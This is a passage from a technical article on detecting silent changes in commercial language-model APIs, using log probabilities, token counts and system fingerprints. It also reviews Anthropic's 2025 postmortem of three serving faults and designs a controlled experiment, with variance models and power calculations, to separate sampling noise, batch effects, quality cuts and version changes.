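| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
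| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also changed more often. The other three changes were on Azure and on xAI, the maker of Grok. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other providers. Two of the 37 changes may be duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint.

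The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues set a strict threshold because they had no record of true changes to check against. Each hour, they computed S from the last 24 readings and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The second condition prevents false alarms on endpoints whose log probabilities always fluctuate widely.

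The threshold makes the 37 suspected changes more credible but probably leaves out many smaller ones. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, a different GPU typically changed the gap between the top two logits by only 0.063, so a provider could probably replace its hardware without approaching the threshold. A mild quantization might also stay below it. A gradual rollout might too, because moving a few per cent of traffic to a new version each day would change each day's average only slightly. Some changes, such as a setting that makes replies end sooner, would not affect the first token.

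OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no large changes in 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate for all providers, they should have had about six, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. OpenAI's endpoints were therefore steadier than most by this measure, and their true rate of large changes was probably below 0.43 a year. This does not conflict with Facchini's result for gpt-4.1, because Facchini's second round was in September 2026, long after the log-probability record ended. A change too small to reach the threshold could also have affected investment decisions.

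Whether a change occurs can depend on the host as well as the model. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in gpt-4o on Azure between June and December 2025, but none in the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's own API during the same months.

That record covers the whole period in which Tschisgale and Wulff looked for daily and weekly cycles in the same snapshot. It makes a large, lasting change of version during their study unlikely, which agrees with their finding of no significant drift. But it cannot show whether there was a daily cycle. Each window of 24 hourly readings covers a full day, so the good and bad hours would cancel out when two windows are compared. Grouping the readings by time of day would be a better test. A weekly cycle would leave small differences between neighbouring days, far below the threshold unless the cycle was extreme.

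Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that recognised the test prompt could return stored log probabilities for it, although Chauvin and colleagues point out that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere.

### Signals that come with every reply

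Many APIs report how many tokens the prompt contained. Random sampling doesn't affect this count, and customers can record it from ordinary requests at no extra cost. If a provider adds ten tokens to its hidden system message, the count for every prompt should rise by ten, while a change in how it splits text into tokens should change the counts by different amounts for different texts.

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts could identify models from the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to pairs of endpoints and measured how often the two counts differed by the same fixed amount. This measure separated same-family pairs from the others in all 12 pairs used to set the threshold. Only six of 12 new pairs gave usable data, however, and the method missed two of the four that belonged to the same family. Matching counts are good evidence that two endpoints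 split and wrap text in the same way, but they do not show that the models are the same. Quantizing a model or moving it to another GPU would not change the count.

OpenAI's system fingerprint should be a more direct signal, because OpenAI advises developers to treat a new fingerprint code as a sign that its system has changed. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026, by sending one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

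| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Two randomly chosen calls to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 would share a fingerprint at most about one time in ten. OpenAI's promise that replies will mostly match when the seed, settings and fingerprint all agree therefore applies to few pairs of calls made at different times. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint represents, so 129 fingerprints do not necessarily mean 129 versions of the model. Most of the differences may have no noticeable effect on replies.

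The codes vary too much to reliably signal a version change, but they can show which snapshot a moving name refers to. The name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two dated versions, which suggests that it pointed to the August snapshot. This use may not last, because OpenAI now describes the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API.

### Why the cause usually stays unknown

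All these tests can show that something changed, but very different causes can produce the same result. Together AI's redirect put a different model behind the old name. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system reported a change at another host, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Without the changelog and Parasail's reply, nobody outside the two companies could have been sure which change involved new weights.

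*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* acknowledges that a difference in text can come from another model, retrieval, tools or other parts of the serving system. A new system prompt or number format would also change the distribution of replies. Facchini's audit has the same problem. Identical prompts rule out a change on the customer's side, but Facchini treats a change in how OpenAI served the model as an interpretation, not an identified cause.

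The pattern of a change sometimes helps identify its cause. On one Chutes endpoint, the listed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. With an open-weight model, a tester can also run quantized and unquantized versions and see which better matches the endpoint.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Prompts with tied answers are even less informative about quality, because they are chosen for their sensitivity to tiny shifts. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using cheap tests to decide when to run a more thorough and expensive investigation.

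## What providers document and what they have admitted

Only the providers can see their routers, batches and kernels, so outsiders can identify causes inside these closed systems only from the providers' incident reports. The providers' documentation also determines which tests a customer can run. As of late 2026, many of the newest models no longer accept the settings that Ouyang, Atil and others used in their repeat tests.

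### Temperature 0 on the newest models

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from requests unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot use any of the three with those models. The guide implies that researchers can still run a test at temperature 0 or read log probabilities on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by switching reasoning off. OpenAI's API reference uses the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in its sample request, but warns only that parameter support can differ between models.

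Anthropic removed its sampling controls in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a temperature or a top-p value, but not both in one request. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5, any value other than the default returns an error from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards. Customers can switch off reasoning on Opus 5 at most of its effort levels, but this does not restore the temperature setting. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, which limits the draw to the k most likely tokens.

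Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept these settings but ignore them, according to the software developer Schmalbach, who cites Google's guide. EvoLink, a company that sells access to models, quotes Google as saying the settings "are deprecated and ignored" and adds that developers get no error or warning.

| Model | Result of asking for T=0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
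| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported unless reasoning is off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Anthropic's API | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Ignored |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |

OpenRouter ignores a temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, while Anthropic rejects it, so the same script could give misleading data through OpenRouter and fail at Anthropic. For an experiment, an ignored setting is more dangerous than an error, because the researcher may attribute ordinary sampling noise to the servers.

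Without a low temperature, detecting small shifts in the logits takes a very large number of queries, even with prompts whose top two tokens are tied. Larger changes in average quality can still be measured, because testing for them does not require a temperature of 0.

Customers are also losing the option to get several completions from one request. Ouyang and colleagues used this option to show that the programs ChatGPT wrote at temperature 0 differed between requests but not within a single request. EvoLink lists Google's setting for multiple completions as unsupported on Gemini 3 models. In notes on OpenAI's API, the developer mixaill76 writes that GPT-5 and gpt-5-mini return an error if a request asks for more than one completion, sets a temperature or seed, or asks for log probabilities. These are third-party summaries and may be out of date for particular models.

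A model that reasons before it answers samples many tokens before its first visible word, and Claude Opus 5 by default returns none of that reasoning as text. Two replies may therefore have diverged long before the first difference a customer can see. Customers can sometimes detect this from the output token count, which includes hidden reasoning because Anthropic bills for it. If two replies have the same visible text but different output counts, their reasoning must have differed.

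### What the providers promise

None of the three companies promises identical replies in these documents. OpenAI's guide to older models offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who fix the seed and every other parameter. Anthropic says temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs", even on the models that accepted it. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes a sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash with temperature 0 and seed 5, but the sample does not show how closely two replies would match.

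In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface marks the seed as deprecated and the newer Responses interface has no such setting. In trendig's test of gpt-4.1-mini, a fixed seed removed much of the sampling noise and left the serving factors visible, so another contributor to the thread goes too far in calling a seed "quite pointless" if the model's probabilities change on every run. Anthropic's list of baseline settings for Claude Fable 5.2 includes neither a seed nor log probabilities.

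Providers still offer snapshots, but often without dates in their names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots keep a version fixed so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but lists only one, the undated gpt-6-astra. Anthropic says that claude-opus-5 is a fixed ID, though it has no date. An undated name is not evidence that a model changes, but it gives customers less to check. With dated names, they could see when a provider replaced one snapshot with another.

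OpenAI's promise also sounds broader than Anthropic's, which covers the weights; Anthropic warns that the software around them can change. Consistent behaviour is hard to verify without a stated tolerance. Facchini's two rounds of tests on gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a year apart, found significantly different patterns of bias, but a customer using the model for another task might not have noticed any change.

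### What a serving fingerprint could show

OpenAI's system fingerprint is a code meant to reveal changes that a snapshot's name doesn't show. In instructions from November 2023, OpenAI said the code would change when the customer altered the request parameters or when OpenAI updated the "numerical configuration" of its servers, which might happen "a few times a year". Ristea and Mavroudis kept their requests fixed in spring 2026 and still received between 37 and 223 different codes per model name in two months. Either OpenAI changes its configuration far more often than it expected, or it runs many configurations at once.

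A researcher could still use the codes to sort replies into groups, even though there are too many codes for them to work well as an alarm. If each of the 11,600 calls to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had asked a question with a right answer, the 129 codes would have divided the scores into groups averaging about 90. With groups of equal size, differences between codes would stand out from chance once they made up about 0.3% of the variance in the scores of single replies. Such differences would show that the serving configuration, or something that changes with it, affects quality. The batch or the cache could still have an effect if no differences appeared, because both can change while the code stays the same.

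The fingerprint field has never been fully dependable. In the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a developer reports getting an empty value instead of a code. Someone replies that, when they last checked, the fingerprint was disabled or broken on every model except one. Ristea and Mavroudis received codes from all six model names they tested, but those names all belong to the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. OpenAI does not support tool calls for GPT-6 Astra in Chat Completions, so anyone who studies that model as an agent must use the Responses interface, which returns no fingerprint.

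### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's replies had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; routing fixed September 4, rollout finished by September 18 | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak on August 31 |
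| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 | None |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | None |
| Faulty selection of top tokens | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, probably some Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26; rolled back September 4 on Haiku 3.5 and September 12 on Opus 3 | None |

The first was a routing fault that sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sharply increased the number of misrouted requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports that misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages would probably go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had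 at least one message misrouted.

The risk of misrouting depended heavily on where a customer bought access. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted on Amazon Bedrock, and fewer than one in 250,000 on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Two researchers who tested the same model in the same week through different services could have reached opposite conclusions and both been correct about the service they used.

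The second fault arose when Anthropic, which runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, misconfigured some TPU servers. An error in a speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious syntax errors in code. Customers using Claude through Amazon or Google were unaffected.

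The third fault was in the sampler, the software that draws each token. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, expecting any errors to affect only the least likely candidates. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to FP32. Two steps could then rank different tokens first, and the sampler sometimes dropped the most probable token from the candidates.

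In a simplified example of how that could happen, one step sets a cut-off at the most likely token's FP32 probability, 0.5012. The next step compares the cut-off with the same probability in BF16, which rounds it to 0.5. That is below the cut-off, so the software discards the token.

Anthropic had seen an earlier form of the problem at T=0 and added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it on August 26, 2025, because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper error in the approximate method, which gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools also changed the behaviour.

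On the open-model servers that researchers have tested, changing the batch size usually shifted the logits only slightly and did not measurably lower accuracy. Anthropic's third fault is an important exception because the batch could remove the model's best candidate altogether. Measurements on software without such faults therefore cannot set an upper limit on how much batching can change a commercial customer's replies.

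For the repair, Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more operations to FP32. These changes could also slightly alter which tokens fell inside a top-p cut-off, and Anthropic suggested that some users might need to adjust their top-p values.

### Why the faults looked like bad luck

When a faulty sampler drops a token, the reply often still looks plausible. In the three-token example at T=1, "red" has a probability of 0.665 and "blue" 0.245. If the sampler drops "red", the probability of "blue" rises to 0.731. But a working sampler also picks "blue" about a quarter of the time, so a user can infer almost nothing from seeing it once. A fault is clear only when the reply contains a token that a working model would hardly ever choose, such as a Thai character in an English sentence.

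Misrouting was even harder to recognise. The postmortem gives the share of misrouted requests but doesn't measure how much worse the replies were. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 4 answered 80% of some set of questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones, and that sticky routing kept each session of 20 questions on one kind of server. Even on the right servers, the model would get 12 or fewer right in about 3% of sessions. With 0.8% of sessions misrouted, as in early August, about seven out of eight sessions that bad would be due to chance. With 16% misrouted, nearly four out of five would be due to misrouting.

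A benchmark would also have been a poor way to detect the fault in early August. On the same assumptions, the average score would have fallen by only 0.16 points, and a tester would have needed about 500,000 replies from before the fault began and as many from after for the drop to be twice its standard error. At the peak, the drop would have been 3.2 points and about 1,300 replies from each period would have been enough, provided the test questions went through the same router as customers' requests.

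Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. According to the postmortem, they were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump to that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, where they could catch a routing error.

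### How much weight the admissions can bear

Anthropic's account is strong evidence that routing, hardware settings and the sampler can each make a leading commercial model worse, because the company could inspect its servers, reverse each change and describe errors that no outsider could have identified from the model's replies. It was less certain about the third fault on Sonnet 4, where it could not reproduce the problem and rolled back the change as a precaution.

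Anthropic also disclosed the faults in stages. An earlier report covered the corrupted output on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which lasted 56.5 hours according to Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). On September 9, Anthropic described the other two faults in its *Model output quality* (2025) incident log and said both were resolved. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second. A single incident notice is therefore weak evidence about how many causes there were or which models they affected.

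In its postmortem, Anthropic says it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). In the incident log, it makes the slightly narrower claim that it never does so intentionally. Quality could still have varied unintentionally with traffic during the third fault, because the errors appeared at certain batch sizes and batch sizes depend on traffic. Anthropic did not report such a pattern. Its statement also doesn't cover other companies or what Anthropic has done since 2025.

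Published incidents probably overrepresent large and visible faults. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it find these faults, and the misrouting had lasted more than three weeks at a low level before complaints jumped. A fault that stayed at 0.8% might have gone on much longer.

A company's silence is therefore hard to interpret. The service may have been stable, nobody may have noticed a fault, or the company may have chosen not to publish one. Companies may also never count routine changes as incidents. For example, Leshin and colleagues' monitoring detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which only then confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers.

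## What a controlled experiment would have to show

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can send the same prompts to a server they control and compare the results. Tschisgale and Wulff proposed such a comparison to test their claim about the time of day. None of the studies so far has compared a server whose replies should not vary, a server with a known load, and hosted endpoints in a single experiment. Such an experiment could rule out several explanations without the providers' help.

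### Three kinds of server

The controlled server runs an open model on the researcher's own GPU, with batch-invariant kernels, no prefix cache and a fixed date in the prompt template. The researcher first uses it to check the apparatus. Repeats of a prompt must give identical replies at T=0, and also at higher temperatures when they use the same seed. If 3,000 repeats show no difference, the true rate of differences is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If any repeat differs, the researcher has to find the fault before going further. On SGLang, each sampling setting needs its own batches, because Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies changed when greedy or top-p requests shared the batch. Once the server passes, the researcher can use it to measure sampling noise alone, since only the random draw varies with new seeds.

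The loaded server runs the same weights on the same type of GPU, but with ordinary kernels, the prefix cache on, and a recording of real traffic, such as *BurstGPT*, replayed in the background. The researcher gives both servers the same seeds. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* describes a similar method for comparing different models, which sample using the same source of randomness. Here both servers run the same model, so any difference between two replies with the same seed comes from the serving. Each week the researcher shifts the traffic recording by several hours so that the busy periods don't always fall at the same time of day.

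The loaded server also provides a way to test the analysis. In two of the weeks, a colleague sends a tenth of the busy-hour calls to a weaker model without telling the analyst. If the analyst can't identify those weeks, finding no quality cut at a commercial provider would be weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The hosted endpoints should include one that offers the same open model, and the researcher should call that host directly. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie) shows that open weights and a temperature of 0 do not make results reproducible when a service such as OpenRouter passes requests to different hosts. For a proprietary model, a natural pair is the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and the undated name gpt-4.1. That family has accepted a temperature and a seed and returned log probabilities and fingerprints.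 Many of the newest models accept none of these controls, so the experiment can include them only at their default settings.

### Settings and timing

Crossing four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with two values of top-p (1 and 0.9) gives eight settings. At temperature 0, changing top-p should make no difference, because top-p never removes the most likely token. A difference there would suggest that the endpoint doesn't apply the settings as documented.

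Crossing temperature with top-p also helps locate a change in the sampling software. If a provider reversed the order of temperature scaling and nucleus selection, replies would change only at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 with top-p at 0.9. Scaling does nothing at a temperature of 1, and there is no cut-off at a top-p of 1. New weights would probably affect all eight settings.

The prompts are 25 questions with clear answers that the model gets right some of the time but not always, because a small decline might not show up on a question it always answers correctly. For eight weeks, the researcher divides each day into 12 two-hour windows and sends one block of calls at a random moment in each, 672 blocks in all. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend covering whole weeks with evenly spaced measurements, at least daily and ideally hourly. Random moments within fixed windows keep the coverage even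 and prevent the blocks from always coinciding with some regular job on the provider's machines.

In each block, every question is sent twice at each of three settings: T=1 with top-p=1, T=0 with top-p=1, and one of the other six settings in rotation. Each endpoint gets these 150 calls in random order, because if all the T=1 calls went first, a rise in traffic a minute later could look like an effect of temperature. Sending each question twice matters because OpenAI routes requests partly by their opening tokens, so two copies of a question will often reach the same machine, while different questions may not. Another ten calls per block request the log probabilities of the first token of a fixed prompt.

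The same program sends all three kinds of server their blocks at the same times. If scores on the controlled server appear to follow a daily cycle, the cycle comes from the researcher's own software or from chance.

### What to record

| Record for each call | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Time of the call, host and region | Whether results follow the clock or a location |
| Returned model name | Whether a moving name has changed |
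| System fingerprint, where there is one | Whether replies differ between server configurations |
| Time to first token, then tokens per second | Signs of a queue or of larger batches |
| Cached prompt tokens | Whether the server reused stored results |
| Prompt token count | Changes to the hidden system message or the token rules |
| Output token count | Differences in hidden reasoning |
| Log probabilities | Shifts that occur before the random draw |
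| Errors and retries | Calls lost at the busiest moments |
| Settings, seed, exact request and full reply | Whether two calls were really identical |

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), an evaluation of situation reports written by language models, keeps a compact log of this kind. For each of 264 outputs, it records a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, the time and the model's public name. Hashes show whether two replies are identical, but not where they diverged or whether the difference mattered, so an experiment on serving factors should keep the text as well.

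A field missing from the records can be impossible to recover later. For one of the datasets that Żatuchin reanalysed, the stored files omit the temperature and the exact model versions. One document gives the temperature as 0.3 and another as 0.7, and there is no way to tell from the records which is right.

### The variance model

For one endpoint at one setting, let Y be the score of reply r to question q in block b:

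$$Y_{qbr} = \mu + \alpha_q + f(t_b) + B_b + (\alpha B)_{qb} + e_{qbr}$$

Here μ is the average score, and α<sub>q</sub> is the difference between question q's average score and μ. The function f contains the patterns the researcher specified in advance, such as a difference between busy and quiet hours or a lasting change in scores from some date. B<sub>b</sub> is any other effect that raises or lowers scores across the whole of block b, and (αB)<sub>qb</sub> is an effect in that block on question q alone. The last term, e, varies from reply to reply and combines sampling noise with every serving factor that changes between calls.

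The share of the variance of single replies to one question that lies between blocks is the intraclass correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_B}{\sigma^2_B + \sigma^2_{\alpha B} + \sigma^2_e}$$

If the researcher leaves f out of the model, σ²<sub>B</sub> also includes variation from the daily pattern and any step change. Comparing the estimates of σ²<sub>B</sub> with and without f shows how much of the variation these planned patterns explain.

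*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* fits a related model by restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method for estimating variance components. It treats temperature as a fixed effect, because researchers choose its values deliberately, and suggests doing the same for top-p. The same approach works here, with blocks as the random effect. A logistic version is better suited to right-or-wrong scores, which can only be 0 or 1. According to Żatuchin, a report by the American standards institute NIST recommends such generalised mixed models, with simulations to estimate their power.

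Neighbouring blocks may share a server state, so the researcher shouldn't treat them as independent when calculating confidence intervals. A moving-block bootstrap, which Żatuchin uses for repeated calls, resamples stretches of consecutive observations, which preserves short-lived similarities between them. Here each stretch would contain several consecutive blocks, such as one day's worth.

Scores can't split e into sampling noise and fast serving factors, but the log probabilities can do so for a single token. If the token's probability p varies from call to call around an average of p̄, serving factors contribute

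$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

of the variance in whether the model draws that token. Suppose p averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within blocks and 0.005 between them. The fast factors then account for 0.04% of the variance and the slow ones for 0.01%. This tells the researcher how large the shifts are at the first token, but not what they do to a whole answer.

On the two local servers, matched seeds allow whole replies to be compared as well. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* offers a common scale that also covers the hosted endpoints. It expresses the variation at a nominal T=0 as an effective temperature, the "background temperature". To estimate this for an endpoint, the researcher could use the controlled server as a reference, raising its temperature from 0 until its replies vary as much as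 the endpoint's. The match would be imperfect because random draws are independent for every reply, while a change of machine or batch can affect several replies in the same way.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Same question twice in a block at T=0 | First-token log probabilities | Average score at T=1 | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | Identical | Constant | Varies only by chance | None |
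| Batch effects | Often different, first diverging at a near-tie | Scatter around a steady average | No consistent change | Scatter may change with load |
| Quality cuts under load | May match or differ | New values appear in busy hours | Lower on most questions in busy hours | Comes and goes with demand |
| Version change | As repeatable as before or not, but the usual reply may change | Move to new values and stay there | May rise on some questions and fall on others | One lasting step across many prompts |

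These explanations can all be true at once, since any endpoint that samples at random has sampling noise regardless of other factors. The experiment would have to show which of the other explanations are needed besides sampling noise to account for the different replies.

Comparing results at two temperatures separates batch effects from quality cuts better than any single measurement, because rounding differences almost disappear at T=1, while a weaker model gives worse answers at every temperature. If T=0 replies become less repeatable at 3 p.m. but average scores at T=1 stay level, larger batches are a plausible cause. If scores fall at both temperatures, rounding is a poor explanation unless scores on the loaded server fall the same way when it is busiest.

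To check for a suspected version change, the researcher compares the snapshot with the moving name, gpt-4.1. If only gpt-4.1's replies changed abruptly, and the returned model name was new, that would suggest a new version behind the moving name. If both changed abruptly at the same time, that would suggest a shared cause, such as new serving software or an edited system message. The change-detection tests described earlier can date the change, and the graded questions can show whether it affected quality.

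A lasting step in the scores can also look like a slow cycle. If scores drop halfway through the eight weeks and stay lower, a spectrum will show extra power at long periods, including those near a week. The researcher should therefore fit any steps before searching for cycles.

### How many calls are enough

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether blocks differ at all, without specifying how. The usual test compares the variation between block averages with the variation within blocks. If a study has k blocks of n calls each, and the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then the smallest intraclass correlation that it will detect 80% of the time is roughly

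$$\rho_{\min} \approx (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{2}{k\,n\,(n-1)}}$$

The number 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% threshold and 0.842 from the required power. With 700 blocks of ten calls, about the size of Tschisgale and Wulff's study, the result is 1.4%. An exact F-test calculation gives 1.5%, and the table uses exact values. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on ρ if the blocks differ exactly as much as expected from sampling noise alone.

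| Blocks | Calls per block | Total calls | Smallest ρ with 80% power | Upper limit after a flat result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 10 | 7,000 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 350 | 20 | 7,000 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 140 | 50 | 7,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 700 | 20 | 14,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 700 | 50 | 35,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For a model that is right 80% of the time, a ρ of 1.5% means that its true accuracy varies between blocks with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With 700 blocks of ten calls, smaller variation would often go undetected. The design proposed here has 672 blocks with 50 calls at each main setting, which lowers the detectable standard deviation to about two points.

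Larger blocks make a shared state easier to detect because the evidence comes from comparing pairs of replies within a block, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the block size. Ten calls make 45 pairs, and 50 make 1,225. Grouping 7,000 calls into 140 blocks of 50 therefore gives a better test of whether blocks differ than using smaller blocks would, but it covers the hours and weekdays more thinly. Each block also has to be short enough for the state to last, because a server change partway through adds to the variation within the block.

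Advice on allocating calls often favors few repeats because it is meant for estimating a benchmark average. For a safety benchmark in which language models act as judges, *Hidden Measurement Error* projects that using three prompt wordings and three judges would cut the standard error of the average by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it only a little further, at 120 times the original cost. An experiment on serving factors still needs repeats to distinguish a shared state from chance.

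In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs of each of two prompts on one model gave only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting even a large difference in the number of brands named. Raising that chance to 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

Testing a specific prediction takes far fewer calls than an open search. Suppose a researcher names certain hours in advance as busy, half of the blocks fall in those hours, and one in ten calls during them goes to a model that scores 50% instead of 80%. Average accuracy in the busy hours is then three points lower. This difference accounts for only 0.13% of the variance, so the general test with 700 blocks of ten calls would detect it about 8% of the time. Comparing average accuracy between the busy and quiet blocks would detect it more than 90% of the time with the same 7,000 calls.

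That calculation assumes the blocks have no other shared variation. If unrelated states contribute a ρ of 0.3% and each block has 50 calls, the variance of a block average is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.003, or about 1.15, and the standard error grows by 7%. The researcher must also choose the busy hours from other data, such as latency in a pilot week, because choosing them after seeing the scores would turn the comparison back into a search.

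### Searching many frequencies

Searching for cycles at every possible period raises the risk of false alarms, as in Tschisgale and Wulff's analysis, which covered 88 frequencies. In an ordinary spectrum of a long series of noise, the power at each frequency follows an exponential distribution, so 5% of frequencies exceed 3.0 times the average power. To keep the chance of even one false peak at 5% across 88 independent frequencies, the threshold has to rise to 7.4 times the average.

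In real spectra, each wave is often spread over neighbouring frequencies, which makes the simple correction inexact. The researcher can instead shuffle the blocks many times and record the highest peak in each shuffled spectrum. A peak in the real data counts only if it is higher than 95% of these recorded peaks. Each block's calls must stay together during shuffling, because separating them would also destroy any state that lasts for a single block.

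Naming a few periods in advance reduces statistical power much less. With three candidates, such as 24 hours, 12 hours and seven days, the threshold is 4.1 times the average. Since the blocks fall at random moments, the researcher would fit sine and cosine waves by regression instead of using a Fourier transform that requires even spacing.

### Why "not significant" is not enough

A test can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the sample was too small. To claim that the time of a call doesn't matter, the researcher needs to state in advance how large an effect would matter and then show that the data exclude an effect that large.

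Suppose the limit is a standard deviation of two percentage points in true accuracy between blocks. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this corresponds to a ρ of 0.25%. With 700 blocks of ten calls, even an estimated ρ of zero would have an upper bound of 1.0%, or four points, so it couldn't support the claim. With 50 calls per block, the upper bound would fall to about 0.2%, or 1.7 points, which is just enough. This bound would apply to the questions, model and weeks that the researcher tested.

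The same reasoning applies to each endpoint separately. To show that two providers differ, the researcher has to estimate the difference between their effects and give its interval. Finding a significant effect at one provider but not at the other isn't enough.

### What only a provider could settle

Even this experiment couldn't separate some causes. When traffic rises, batches grow, caches fill up and discard old entries, and the provider may switch on more machines, so these changes tend to happen at the same times of day. A drop in quality at 3 p.m. could come from a deliberate switch to a quantized model, from a different type of GPU, or from a fault that occurs only at certain batch sizes, like the one in Anthropic's sampler in 2025. The loaded server can show whether ordinary software loses quality under heavy load, but it can't reproduce a fault in code that the researcher has never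 seen.

A lasting shift in the results is also ambiguous, because new weights, a new number format and an edited system message can all change the log probabilities and the scores. The prompt token count may reveal a longer system message, but not one reworded to the same length. On endpoints that return neither log probabilities nor repeatable seeded replies, the experiment cannot separate serving factors that change with every call from sampling noise.

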